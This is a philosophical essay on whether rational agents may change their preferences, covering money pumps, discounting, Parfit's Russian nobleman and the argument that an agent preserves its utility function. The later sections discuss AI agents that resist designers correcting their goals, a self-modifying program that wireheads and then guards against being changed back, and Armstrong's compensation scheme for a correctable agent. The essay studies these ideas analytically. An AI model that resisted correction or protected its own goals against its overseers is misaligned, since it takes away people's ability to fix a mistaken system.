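People rarely decide to want something new. A stroke, for example, can leave a keen cook indifferent to food. Pettigrew (2020), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, notes that our values sometimes change because of decisions we make, such as having a child, and sometimes because of forces beyond our control, as when our political views shift with age.

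Forces beyond a VNM-rational agent's control can also change its preferences. Suppose the agent that ranks a holiday in Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam third drinks coffee that somebody has spiked with a drug that reverses its preferences. Its utility function changes from u to −u. The agent now ranks Amsterdam first, and it prefers lottery M to lottery L whenever it used to prefer L to M. It still ranks lotteries by the expected value of a single function, so a different drug every morning could give it a different utility function every day without breaking an axiom.

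Rationality might still forbid such changes in some other way. Philosophers call a requirement synchronic if it concerns how things ought to be at one time, and diachronic if it concerns how they ought to be across time. *Diachronic Norms of Rationality* defines a requirement as irreducibly diachronic if someone can fail to satisfy it without violating any synchronic requirement. A ban on changing one's utility function would have to be irreducibly diachronic.

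The usual definition of rationality in economics doesn't forbid preferences from changing. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, point out that it requires only transitive, reflexive and complete preferences (reflexive meaning that every option is at least as good as itself) and actions that maximise utility. They compare a person who disagrees with her later self to two people who disagree with each other, neither of whom is irrational for disagreeing. The main argument for forbidding such changes is that an agent whose preferences change can lose money and get nothing in return.

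### Paying to swap and paying to swap back

An agent owns a voucher for B, which the seller will deliver on Friday. On Monday the agent prefers A, and would pay up to 3 to have A instead. A trader offers to swap the voucher for one for A, for a fee of 1, and the agent accepts. By Tuesday its preference has reversed, and it would pay up to 3 to have B instead of A. The trader offers to swap back for another 1, and the agent accepts again. On Friday it receives B, having paid 2. If it had refused both offers, it would have received B without paying anything. Since the agent prefers more money to less on both days, B minus 2 is worse than B according to both Monday's and Tuesday's utility functions.

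The late delivery is essential to the example. Someone who pays to move from the suburbs to the city centre, and pays to move back five years later, has had five years in the centre for her money, whereas the agent with the voucher never got to use A.

This is a money-pump argument. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses such arguments to defend the axioms of expected utility theory. It requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing to someone who knows more than you isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality. An agent that doesn't expect its preference to reverse fails this condition. It loses 2 because, unlike the trader, it couldn't predict its own tastes.

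Suppose the agent knows on Monday about both offers and the reversal. It can reason backwards, as Alice does in the promise game. If it holds A on Tuesday, it will pay 1 to get B back, and if it still holds B, it will keep it. Accepting Monday's offer therefore leads to B minus 2 and refusing leads to B, so the agent refuses and the trader earns nothing.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

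The economists Robert Strotz (1955) and Peter Hammond (1976) studied how an agent might plan when its tastes will change. A naive agent starts on whatever plan is best by its present utility function, while a sophisticated agent considers only plans that it will actually carry out. Later writers added the resolute agent, which picks the best plan by its present utility function and sticks to it even if it later prefers something else.

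In the voucher example, the naive agent pays 1 on Monday to swap B for A, planning to keep A. On Tuesday it abandons the plan and pays 1 again to swap back. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would swap back, so it keeps B, although on Monday it would much rather have A. The resolute agent swaps on Monday and refuses to swap back on Tuesday.

A sophisticated agent may also be able to commit itself. Suppose that on Monday the trader offers to stamp the new voucher as non-exchangeable for an extra fee. Having A is worth 3 to Monday's agent and the swap costs 1, so it will pay any fee below 2 for the stamp. The table uses a fee of 1, counts the less attractive item as 0 on each day, and subtracts whatever the agent has paid.

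| Agent | Final result | Value by Monday's function | Value by Tuesday's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | B minus 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Sophisticated, without a stamp | B | 0 | 3 |
| Sophisticated, with a stamp | A minus 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Resolute | A minus 1 | 2 | −1 |

Both functions rank the naive agent's result below keeping B, so the naive agent has wasted its money. Buying the stamp is good by Monday's function and bad by Tuesday's, so the earlier self has paid to override the later self's preference. Both functions rank the resolute agent's result above the stamped voucher, because the resolute agent achieves the same thing without paying for the stamp. Whether an agent could rationally stick to a plan it no longer prefers matters most when others are predicting what it will do.

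In an example from Miller and Yampolskiy, you want to play video games today and clean your room tomorrow, but tomorrow you will again want to play and leave the cleaning for the next day. If you are naive, you sincerely expect to clean tomorrow, and the room stays dirty. If you are sophisticated, you might clean half the room today, or promise your roommate $1,000 if you haven't cleaned it by tomorrow night.

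### A loss that foresight does not prevent

A cleverer trader can still make money from the sophisticated agent. Suppose the agent starts with a voucher for A, which it prefers to B on Monday. It knows that on Tuesday the trader will offer to exchange A for B at a price of 1, and that it will accept. That would leave it with B minus 1, which is worth −1 by Monday's function. On Monday the trader offers to stay away on Tuesday for a fee of 2. The agent pays, because it then ends up with A minus 2, which is worth 1 by Monday's function.

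The agent has paid 2 to keep something it already had. If it had refused both offers, it would have kept A for nothing, which is better by 2 according to both Monday's and Tuesday's functions. A naive agent wouldn't have paid the trader to stay away, because it would have expected to go on wanting A. The agent pays the second trader because of the same foresight that protected it from the first.

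*Money-Pump Arguments* describes a similar scheme against cyclic preferences. An agent holds A and simultaneously prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The trader first offers to let it keep A for good for a small fee. If it refuses, he offers to swap A for B, and if it refuses that too, he offers to swap A for C. The agent foresees that it would accept C at the last step, so it would accept B one step earlier to avoid ending up with C. Its first choice is therefore effectively between A minus the fee and B, and it prefers A minus the fee. It pays to keep A, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

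One might reply that each choice was sensible given what the agent expected to do later. *Money-Pump Arguments* agrees, and attributes the fault to the structure of the agent's preferences. The agent can't rely on itself to keep A because those preferences form a cycle. This answer works for cyclic preferences because a single ranking is defective. It is much less convincing for the agent with the vouchers, since neither Monday's ranking nor Tuesday's has a defect, and the book's own examples keep the agent's preferences constant throughout.

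Two people can suffer the same loss without either being irrational. Suppose Ann controls the voucher on Monday and wants A, Ben controls it on Tuesday and wants B, and they share a bank account. Ann will pay the trader to stay away for the same reason the single agent does. Ann and Ben would both have been better off if they had refused every offer, but they have no way of making an agreement that Ben will keep. The loss therefore shows that the single agent is irrational only if one person at two times ought to agree with herself in a way that two people need not agree with each other, and anyone who already believes this doesn't need the trader example to establish it.

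The argument gives an agent a practical reason to prevent changes in its preferences or prepare for them, particularly when the changes are predictable and others can profit from them. But it doesn't show that an agent is irrational if its preferences change with age or because of something it drank.

### Hyperbolic discounting

Sometimes it is hard to say whether an agent's utility function has changed. Consider an agent that discounts the future, meaning that it values a reward less the later it comes. It values a payment at its amount divided by one plus the delay in days, which is the simplest form of what economists call hyperbolic discounting. It can have either 100 on day 30 or 110 on day 31. On day 0, the larger payment is worth 110/32, or about 3.44, and the smaller one 100/31, or about 3.23, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger payment. On day 30, the smaller payment is worth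 100 and the larger one 110/2, or 55, so the agent takes the 100.

| Day on which the agent judges | Value of 100 on day 30 | Value of 110 on day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.23 | 3.44 |
| 21 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 100 | 55 |

Between day 0 and day 30, the agent learns nothing new and keeps using the same formula. One could therefore say that it has the same utility function over amounts and delays throughout. On day 30 it still prefers 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30 days.

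But "100 in 30 days" describes different events when said on day 0 and on day 30. A full description of an outcome includes the date the money arrives. If we describe the payments by date, the agent's ranking of the same two outcomes reverses on day 21. By the definition used here, its utility function changes every day, because the formula measures delay from the current day. Similarly, two people at opposite ends of a table can both follow the rule "I want the dish nearest to me" and want different dishes.

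Economists' standard form of discounting doesn't have this effect. It multiplies the value of a payment by a fixed number δ between 0 and 1 for each day of delay. With δ = 0.99, the two payments are worth 73.97 and 80.55 on day 0, and 100 and 108.9 on day 30. Both values grow by the same factor, 1/0.99³⁰. This is only a rescaling, so the agent has the same utility function on both days. With hyperbolic discounting, the value of the first payment grows by a factor of 31 and that of the second by a factor of 16, so no rescaling can turn one day's function into the other's.

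We can't conclude that rational agents must discount in the standard way. Miller and Yampolskiy report that the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed the standard form in 1937, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary. They also report that almost every other form of discounting leads to reversals, and that an agent that can borrow and lend at a fixed rate of interest will discount money in the standard way. It will do so whatever its tastes, since it can take whichever payment is worth more at that rate and then borrow or save to have the money when it wants it. Its preference between dated payments is then derived from the interest rate, and tells us little about when it would like to consume things.

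The hyperbolic agent has a use for commitments, which is a practical sign that its function changes. On day 0 it would give up something to guarantee that it receives the 110, because it knows that it will otherwise take the 100. An agent with the same information and the same ranking of dated outcomes on both days would have no reason to restrict its later choices. Miller and Yampolskiy add that the hyperbolic agent can't approve of its later preferences. If on day 0 it wanted its later self to take the 100, it would already have that preference, and there would be no conflict. They suggest that an agent able to rewrite its utility function could remove the conflict by measuring every delay from one fixed date.

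### Parfit's Russian

An agent that foresees a change in its preferences has to decide how much its later preferences should count. The simplest answer is that it should maximise expected utility by its present utility function. It may still give weight to its later preferences, because its present function can assign utility to satisfying them. Many people who save for retirement don't know what they will want to spend the money on, and would like their older selves to be able to choose. The difficult cases are those in which the agent now objects to what it will later want.

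Parfit (1984) describes such a case in *Reasons and Persons*. A young nineteenth-century Russian, usually called the Russian nobleman, will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless he revokes it with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man who asks as a corrupted later self and of her young husband as no longer existing. In middle age he does ask, and she refuses.

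Parfit thinks she is right to refuse. On his view, a person's identity over time consists in psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, and in overlapping chains of them. The connections come in degrees and usually weaken over decades. When they are weak enough, we can sensibly speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife made her promise to the earlier self, so the later one can't release her from it.

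The same view leads Parfit to reject the principle that a rational person must care equally about every part of his future. He grants for the sake of argument that it is irrational to care less about a pain merely because it is further in the future. But he thinks a person may care less about it because he is less closely connected to the future self who will feel it. One might object that all parts of my future are equally mine. Parfit answers that all my relatives, including distant cousins, are in one sense equally my relatives, but this doesn't entitle my cousins to the same inheritance as my children.

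Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that Parfit applies his principle to only one of the spouses' commitments. If the middle-aged man is a different self, then the young man has no right to sign away that man's land, because on Parfit's own account nobody can bind someone else by a promise. The young man could give away only what his own self would inherit, so the question of revoking the gift would never come up. Beck adds that if twenty years are enough to produce a new husband, they have probably also produced a new wife, who never promised anything. If both have changed only partly, she keeps some of her obligation and he keeps some of his right to release her from it.

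Beck's first point is hard to answer, and Parfit's remarks on imprudence make it harder. Parfit discusses a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that he may suffer for it fifty years later. Parfit argues that this is morally wrong, because we shouldn't treat our future selves in ways it would be wrong to treat other people. He compares future selves to future generations, who have no vote and whose interests need protection. By that standard, a middle-aged landowner who lost his estate because of a document someone else signed seems to have a complaint. One could defend the young man by arguing that the peasants have a better claim to the land than either of his selves, but this defence relies on the merits of socialism rather than on the nature of persons.

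### Averaging over past, present and future selves

When Pettigrew was considering whether to adopt a child, his values at the time might have favoured remaining childless, while his values as a parent might have favoured adopting. He concluded that he should treat himself as something like a corporation made up of selves with different values. He proposes that a person should evaluate each outcome by a weighted average of the utilities that their past, present and possible future selves assign to it, and maximise the expected value of that average. Selves that are more closely connected to the present one, or share more of its values, get more weight, and past selves have some claim because of the sacrifices they made.

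To apply this to Parfit's Russian, suppose that as a boy he looked forward to being a landowner, and that he gives his past, present and future selves weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3.

| Self | Weight | Utility of giving the land away | Utility of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boy | 0.1 | 0 | 4 |
| Young socialist | 0.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Middle-aged landowner | 0.3 | 0 | 10 |
| Weighted average | | 6 | 3.4 |

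On these numbers, he should give the land away. But the unit of each self's scale is arbitrary, so we can write the landowner's utilities as 0 and 30 without changing any of the three selves' preferences. The average for keeping the land then becomes 0.1 · 4 + 0.6 · 0 + 0.3 · 30 = 9.4, and he should keep it.

The most serious objection to Pettigrew's proposal for a VNM-rational agent is that averaging the selves' utilities makes sense only if they are on a common scale, and the selves' preferences over lotteries don't determine one. We would need additional information, for instance that a certain pleasure matters exactly as much to the young man as another does to the older one. Perhaps such comparisons are possible within one life, where memory and shared habits provide some evidence, but they would still have to come from outside expected utility theory.

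Even with a common scale, averaging may not end the conflict between the selves, because each self's weight depends on how close it is to the self who is choosing. In middle age, the landowner is the present self and the socialist is a past one. If the landowner gives himself a weight of 0.7 and the socialist 0.3, and ignores the boy, keeping the land scores 7 and giving it away scores 3. The young man would therefore still want to bind his older self, who would still want to be free.

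### Rationality at a single time

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Brian Hedden denies that any fundamental requirements of rationality apply across time. He defends two theses about what attitudes a person ought to have at a given moment. The first is that the attitudes she ought to have don't depend directly on her attitudes at other times. The second is that her beliefs about her own past and future attitudes should play the same role as her beliefs about other people's. Applying these theses to belief, Hedden argues that what you ought to believe depends on your present perspective, and that we can know what someone ought to believe without first knowing who she is. Suppose a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and builds two exact copies, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original, but we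 can work out what each copy should believe from its evidence without settling this.

In *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (2013), Hedden gives a variation on Parfit's Russian. A fervent leftist of 20 knows that he will inherit $100,000 at 60, and that by then he will be a fervent rightist. He can now sign a contract that will send $50,000 of the inheritance to left-wing causes. At 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. If he makes both donations, they will cancel out.

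| What he does | His ranking at 20 | His ranking at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only to the left | 1st | 4th |
| Gives to neither | 2nd | 2nd |
| Gives to both | 3rd | 3rd |
| Gives only to the right | 4th | 1st |

At 20 he prefers to sign, whatever he expects to do at 60, and at 60 he prefers to give to the right, whatever he did at 20. He therefore makes both donations and gives away his whole inheritance to no effect, although at both ages he would have preferred to make neither. Foresight doesn't help him, because signing is the better choice at 20 even when he correctly predicts the later donation. He is in a prisoner's dilemma with his older self, with the same structure as the case in which two prisoners each do better by betraying the other but would both be better off if neither did.

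Hedden argues that the man needn't have been irrational at any point, even though he did something he disapproved of throughout. Only the decisions open to a person at a given moment can be rational or irrational, on Hedden's view, and a sequence of actions that takes forty years isn't among them. If the young man believes that a decision made now will settle what he does at 60, he ought to decide to give to the left and never to the right, and it would be irrational to sign the contract and leave the rest open. If he doesn't believe this, signing is the best he can do, and so is the later donation when the time comes. In that case he has made no irrational decision, just as the two prisoners needn't have made one.

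Hedden's account fits the four axioms well, since they too apply to one moment at a time, but it may seem to permit too much. Hedden describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics at every meal without having learnt anything new. Frank seems plainly irrational, and Hedden can agree, because on his view the same evidence supports the same beliefs at breakfast and at lunch. This explanation doesn't carry over to preferences, because the axioms don't specify anything like evidence that would settle whether to prefer Cardiff or Amsterdam. Someone who never settled anywhere because they wanted to live in Cardiff at breakfast, in Amsterdam at lunch and in Bangkok by the evening would still satisfy the axioms each time.

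That is probably the best objection to Hedden's view as applied to preferences, but it may show only that such a person is unfortunate. At each meal she has a good reason to want her preferences to last, because otherwise she won't get what she wants at that moment. This reason comes from her present utility function, so we don't need a requirement across time to explain it. If her preferences change anyway, she has failed to get what she wanted, which also happens to rational people.

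*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues against Hedden that rationality includes at least one norm that applies across time, which is to fill in the details of one's partial plans. For example, someone who has decided to spend Christmas in Cardiff should at some point work out how to get there. If this is right, Hedden's general thesis is false. But a requirement to book a train while she still plans to go doesn't require her to keep preferring Cardiff.

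## Whether the agent would choose to replace its own utility function

A machine that makes paperclips and wants as many of them as possible might find a way to rewrite its own utility function, and consider wanting thumbtacks instead. If it made the change, it would make thumbtacks from then on and produce fewer paperclips. Since it now wants paperclips, it would leave its utility function alone.

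The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued along these lines in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), as did the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). They wrote about artificial agents, but their reasoning applies to any agent that can choose what it will want. As *Institutional AI* (2026) restates it, an agent is more likely to pursue its present final goals in the future if it still has them then. Omohundro thought there were exceptions, which are easier to find once the argument is laid out in steps.

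### The argument in four premises

1. The agent judges the change by the utility function it has now.
2. This function concerns what happens in the world, and assigns no value to having one utility function or another.
3. The change affects the world only through the choices the agent makes afterwards.
4. If the agent keeps its function, its later choices will be at least as good by that function as the choices it would make with a new one.

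Let u be the agent's present utility function and v the new one. The agent evaluates the change by u, which does not depend on which function the agent has. The change affects the world only through the agent's later choices. The agent therefore only has to compare the expected value of u if u guides those choices with the expected value of u if v does. By the last premise, this value is at least as high if u guides them, so the agent never strictly prefers to change.

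The last premise sounds plausible because a later self that still has u could imitate one that has v. For example, a paperclip maker could act like a thumbtack maker if doing so led to more paperclips.

Suppose the machine has enough wire for 1,000 paperclips or 1,500 thumbtacks. Its current utility function, u, is the number of paperclips, and the alternative, v, is the number of thumbtacks. Under u, keeping u has a utility of 1,000 and switching to v has a utility of 0. The machine decides using u, so it keeps u. Switching would have a utility of 1,500 under v, but that can't be compared with 1,000 under u because the two functions have no common scale.

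For the same reason, the agent would keep its attitude to risk. Suppose the new function still concerns only paperclips, but values them at the square root of their number. The machine would rank definite numbers of paperclips as before. But suppose it will later have to choose between 1,000 paperclips for certain and an even chance of 2,500 or none. By u, the gamble is worth 1,250, so the unchanged machine takes it. By the square-root function, the gamble is worth 1/2 · 50 = 25 and the certain 1,000 about 31.6, so the changed machine refuses. By u, the change would therefore mean an expected loss of 250 paperclips.

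Under this argument, the agent can be indifferent to replacing its utility function. Suppose the new function counts each paperclip as 1 and each thumbtack as 1/2. The wire is then worth 1,000 as paperclips and 750 as thumbtacks, so the changed machine would still make only paperclips, even though its utility function is different. Keeping u and replacing it are therefore both worth 1,000 by u, and the axioms permit the machine to do either. But the machine strictly prefers to keep u if there is any chance that it will one day get wire that can make 1,000 paperclips or 3,000 thumbtacks, because the changed machine might turn that wire into thumbtacks.

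### What has been proved

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gave a mathematical version of the argument. His agent takes an action at each step and then receives an observation. Its policy specifies two things after every history, namely what to do now and which policy to use next, so the agent can replace its own decision-making at any time. The value of a policy is

u(history so far) + γ · (expected value of the next policy)

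where γ discounts the future, as δ does in economists' standard form of discounting. The same u appears at every step, however often the policy changes, which builds in the premise that the agent judges by its present function.

Hibbard assumed that γ is constant, that the environment can't read or write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. He proved that under these assumptions, the best policy never replaces itself. If replacing it were strictly better after some history, the replacement would have to do better after at least one possible next observation. But by definition, the best policy already makes the highest-value choice after that observation, so no replacement can do better.

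Hibbard argues that an agent can improve its beliefs even if it would never choose to replace its utility function. The agent learns a more accurate model of the world from past observations. It can't assess that model in advance, because it would have to use its old model to do so. A proposed utility function is different, because the agent can use its current function to assess the consequences of adopting it.

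In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) examined when the argument fails. They assumed that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time, which exaggerates what most agents can do, and compared three ways of evaluating the future. A hedonistic agent rates future events by whatever utility function it will have when they happen. An ignorant agent uses its present function, but assumes that modifying itself won't change how it acts. A realistic agent also uses its present function, but correctly predicts how a modification will change its behaviour.

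To see the difference, suppose the paperclip machine turns 80% of its wire into paperclips every day, and u assigns this a value of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If γ is 0.9, the daily values add up to 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. The machine can switch to a function that assigns 1 to everything. It would then have no reason to make paperclips and, we suppose, would stop.

| Agent | Function it uses to rate the future | Behaviour it expects after switching | Value of keeping u | Value of switching |
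|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | More paperclips | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | u | More paperclips | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | u | No paperclips after today | 8 | 0.8 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its utility function. Everitt and colleagues proved that it can't do better than adopting a function that gives everything the top rating, even if it correctly predicts its later behaviour. Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with the instruction "return 1". After that, it only needs to make sure that nobody changes the function back.

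Self-modification makes no difference to the value the ignorant agent calculates. The agent therefore has no reason to avoid a modification that will ruin its later choices, and may damage itself by accident.

Everitt and colleagues proved that the realistic agent makes only harmless modifications. If its first policy is the best one by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will act equally well by that function. It might rewrite itself to calculate faster, or change what it would do in situations it will never bring about, such as after melting down its own wire cutter. This result is stronger than Hibbard's, which shows only that one of the best policies never modifies itself, because it rules out harmful modifications under all of the best policies, however the agent breaks ties.

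Both proofs depend on assumptions that correspond to premises of the informal argument. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the utility function can't take modifications into account, and modifications can affect what the agent observes only through its actions. They also call it nearly a tautology that the realistic agent does well by its original function, since they define this agent as one that correctly predicts its behaviour and judges it by that function. The results about the other two agents are more informative because they show what happens when an agent lacks one of these abilities.

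A VNM-rational agent with accurate beliefs about its own future is realistic. An ignorant agent can also satisfy the axioms, which don't require true beliefs. The hedonistic agent is harder to classify. If it would give up every future paperclip for higher ratings, then it wants high ratings, and u never represented its preferences over outcomes. Such an agent doesn't refute the argument, but people who build or describe an agent can be wrong about which function it maximises.

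### Marian and the blue wall

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that a rational agent must preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Defenders of goal preservation appeal only to means-rationality, since they want their argument to hold for an agent with almost any final goal.

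In one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish the wall. She knows this but doesn't press the button. Southan and colleagues think she is never means-irrational, because she paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and when she doesn't paint on the second day, she no longer has a goal that requires it.

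Some support for this comes from how philosophers state the requirement to take the means to one's ends. On the wide-scope view, which Way defends in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, the requirement is to intend the necessary means or not intend the end, so someone who gives up the end complies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* mentions a third way to comply, which is to stop believing that the means is necessary, and an objection that the three ways don't seem equally rational. For example, if you want to catch an early train but don't feel like getting up, persuading yourself that it leaves at noon is less rational than deciding not to travel.

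The obvious reply to Southan and colleagues is that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She wants the wall to be blue then, and knows that it won't be unless she presses. They call this the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will later lack something you need, as Marian would if she threw away her brushes. But they think that losing the goal itself is different, because Marian will never fail to achieve a goal while she still has it.

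This answer treats means-rationality as a matter of avoiding failure, whereas the delay objection is about taking the means. Suppose a dying man wants his daughter to go to university and knows that she can't afford it unless he writes a will. He doesn't write one. When she has to turn down her place, he is dead and has no goals, so there is no time at which he has the goal and fails to achieve it. He was still irrational not to write the will. He loses his goals only because he dies, while Marian could have kept hers, but that difference seems to make her decision harder to defend.

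Expected utility theory is stricter than the wide-scope requirement here. Suppose on the first day Marian assigns utility 1 to a blue wall and 0 to a half-painted one. Pressing the button is then worth 1 and not pressing it is worth 0. If she could press it without any downside and doesn't, either she has failed to maximise expected utility that day or these numbers don't represent what she wants.

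These numbers may well be wrong, because she may want the wall to be blue only if she will still care about its colour. She would then assign 1 to a blue wall that she cares about and 1 to a half-painted wall that she doesn't care about, so she would be indifferent between pressing the button and leaving it. Many ordinary wants are conditional in this way. People who order a curry for tomorrow evening want it assuming they will still feel like curry. But hardly any parents want their children to be safe only while they themselves still care about them.

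Southan and colleagues don't deny that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. They claim only that abandoning it isn't irrational, and they may be right about goals that include the condition "if I still have this goal". For a VNM-rational agent whose goals have no such condition, the premise that it judges the change by its present utility function holds.

### An agent that does not mind being changed

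Designers may give an artificial agent the wrong utility function and later want to correct it. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist, for the reasons given in the four-premise argument. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described an agent that would have no reason to resist, because it is compensated for exactly what it expects to lose from the change.

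Suppose the designers of the paperclip machine may want to switch it to thumbtacks. If it isn't switched, it expects to make 1,000 paperclips, and if it is, it expects to make 1,500 thumbtacks. They therefore have it rate a future in which it is switched at

thumbtacks + (expected paperclips if not switched − expected thumbtacks if switched) = 1,500 + (1,000 − 1,500) = 1,000

Both futures are worth 1,000, so the machine will neither resist the switch nor try to bring it about. After the switch, the amount in brackets is fixed, and the machine makes as many thumbtacks as it can.

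Compensation removes the machine's reason to resist the switch but gives it no reason to protect the switch. If the switch contains enough wire for one paperclip, the machine will take it apart, because doing so raises the expected value from 1,000 to 1,001. The compensation also depends on what the machine expects. Ending up with 1,500 thumbtacks is worth 1,000 if it expected 1,500, but only 500 if it expected 2,000. Its utility function must therefore depend on its own preferences and expectations as well as on paperclips and thumbtacks, but the argument for goal preservation assumes that the function doesn't depend on those preferences and expectations.

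### Wanting to want something else

An agent that cares which utility function it has can have a straightforward reason to change it. Omohundro gave an extreme example, in which an agent's utility is the length of time for which its utility function assigns 0 to every outcome. The agent can get utility only by adopting that function. After that, it has no reason to do anything, including change back.

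In a less contrived case, a woman retires and finds that nothing interests her much. She wants, for its own sake, to care deeply about something again. Gardening bores her, but she takes it up because she has seen other people come to love it. If an absorbing interest would add 10 to her utility and the boring months would subtract 4, an even chance of success makes gardening worth trying, since 1/2 · 10 − 4 = 1.

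In the first month, she has only a derived preference for gardening, which rests on her wish for an interest. If someone could guarantee her an equally absorbing interest in chess, she would let the garden die. A year later, she would refuse the same offer because she now cares about what happens to the garden itself. She ranks the same two outcomes differently, so her utility function has changed, and she brought this about on purpose.

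Schmidtz (2008) notes that social scientists normally treat reason as a guide to means only, and tries to give a psychologically plausible account of how people can also be rational in adopting ends. His model covers the retired woman's case, but she can also adopt new ends rationally within expected utility theory, provided that her present utility function assigns some value to what she will come to want.

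A defender of the argument could object that we can explain any change by inventing a wish to change, but an agent's other choices can provide evidence of whether it has that wish. For example, someone who wants an absorbing interest should also be willing to try joining a choir or learning carpentry. An agent may also want to keep its present utility function for its own sake, and would then refuse changes that the argument allows. There is no general reason to expect agents that care about their own preferences to keep them or to change them.

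### Goals that stop making sense

In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues on different grounds that a rational agent can revise its final goal. He observes that engineers call a machine autonomous if it can operate without human guidance, while philosophers usually mean that it can decide for itself what to aim at. Many people think an artificial agent can't be autonomous in the philosophers' sense, because changing its final goal would work against that goal. Totschnig argues that this view relies on questionable assumptions about the nature of goals and values, and that an agent with general intelligence may well modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops.

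Suppose someone's only final goal is to keep the souls of the dead at peace, and she later concludes that there are no souls. She now believes that no action can advance this goal, so her old utility function ranks all her options equally. Adopting a new goal, such as comforting the bereaved, is no worse by that function than keeping the old one. The four-premise argument therefore gives her no reason to refuse the new goal or to accept it.

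However, this requires her to be completely certain that souls don't exist. If she thinks there is one chance in a million that they do, any action that would help them has a slightly higher expected utility than one that wouldn't, and she has no other goal that could outweigh this difference. By her old function, she should spend the rest of her life on souls that almost certainly don't exist, and should refuse to adopt a new goal that would distract her. Few people would behave like this, perhaps because they have many goals, or because Totschnig is right that people don't hold a goal fixed while everything they believe about it changes.

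New knowledge can also leave a goal unclear. A paperclip maker that learns of plastic clips, or of clips made of a single molecule, has to decide whether they count. In doing so, it may only be extending its utility function, like the person who discovered turmeric. If it already had complete preferences about plastic clips before it heard of them, it has nothing to revise. Totschnig's argument is therefore more convincing for agents whose goals are incomplete, which probably includes people and may include any artificial agent that resembles them.

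### When keeping the function costs something

Storing a utility function takes up resources that an agent could use for something else. Omohundro pointed out that if the function takes up a large share of the agent's resources, the agent may do better to forget parts it doesn't expect to need.

Suppose the paperclip machine's utility function includes a table of how much each of ten thousand discontinued types of paperclip is worth. The memory that holds the table contains enough metal for 50 more paperclips. If the machine is certain that it will never have to choose between discontinued types, it should melt down the memory. Suppose instead that it will have to with probability p, and that its choices without the table would then be worse by the equivalent of 2,000 paperclips. It should still melt down the memory if 2,000p is less than 50, which means p is below 2.5%. Afterwards it will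 be indifferent between types of paperclip that it used to rank, so its utility function has changed, and it used the old one to choose the change.

People face similar choices when a treatment has side effects. A musician with crippling migraines might be offered a drug that would cure them but also leave her indifferent to music. Suppose that, by her present utility function, curing the migraines adds 30 and losing her love of music subtracts 20. She should take the drug, though she would pay a good deal for one that cured the migraines and left her love of music alone. She knowingly chooses a change in her preferences, but only as a side effect of the cure.

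These cases violate the premise that a change affects the world only through the agent's later choices. The premise also fails when other people can detect the agent's preferences and respond to them, as Alice does in the promise game. Hibbard excludes such detection by assuming that the environment can't read the agent's program.

Storage space and side effects are probably not important for most agents. A goal like "as many paperclips as possible" takes little space to store, and an agent that can edit its own program precisely can avoid most side effects. These exceptions matter more for agents with complicated values and crude means of changing themselves, such as humans.

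### Limited self-control and limited computation

The remaining premise compares the agent's later choices under its old and new utility functions, and assumes that a later self with the old function will act well on it. A woman who wants only to be healthy in old age may know that she is bad at exercising. She expects to run once a week if she runs only for her health, and three times a week if she comes to love running. Her present utility function therefore favors coming to love running, and she might join a running club in the hope of picking up its members' enthusiasm.

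Once she loves running for its own sake, she may harm her health by running on an injured knee. If she expects this to undo the benefit of the extra runs, she should keep her current preferences and run once a week. A version of herself who cared only about health, and ran three times a week regardless of how she felt, would be better than either of these by her present utility function. The argument for goal preservation is right about that version, but she doesn't expect to become that person.

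It is also unclear whether she is VNM-rational. If she would rather go for a run than stay on the sofa, but stays anyway, she isn't acting on her preferences. If she now prefers the sofa, and has learnt nothing new since she planned the run, her utility function has already changed, as the hyperbolic agent's does. Either way, her later self won't both have her old function and act on it. She is choosing between two ways of departing from that function, and she has reason to choose the one that leaves her healthier.

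Limits on computation cause a similar difficulty. A chess player who cares only about winning would ideally work out which moves lead to checkmate. But with about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking four moves ahead for each player means considering 30⁸, or roughly 656 billion, sequences, and most of them end before anyone has won. Even after searching them all, a player who thought only about checkmate would have no basis for choosing between most moves. A player who also values having more pieces than the opponent can choose sensibly and wins more games.

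The player could get this benefit without changing her utility function. She could still want only to win and keep pieces as a rule of thumb, so that her preference for keeping them derives from her preference for winning. If she could then force checkmate by giving up her queen, she would do it, whereas a player who had come to value pieces enough for their own sake would keep the queen.

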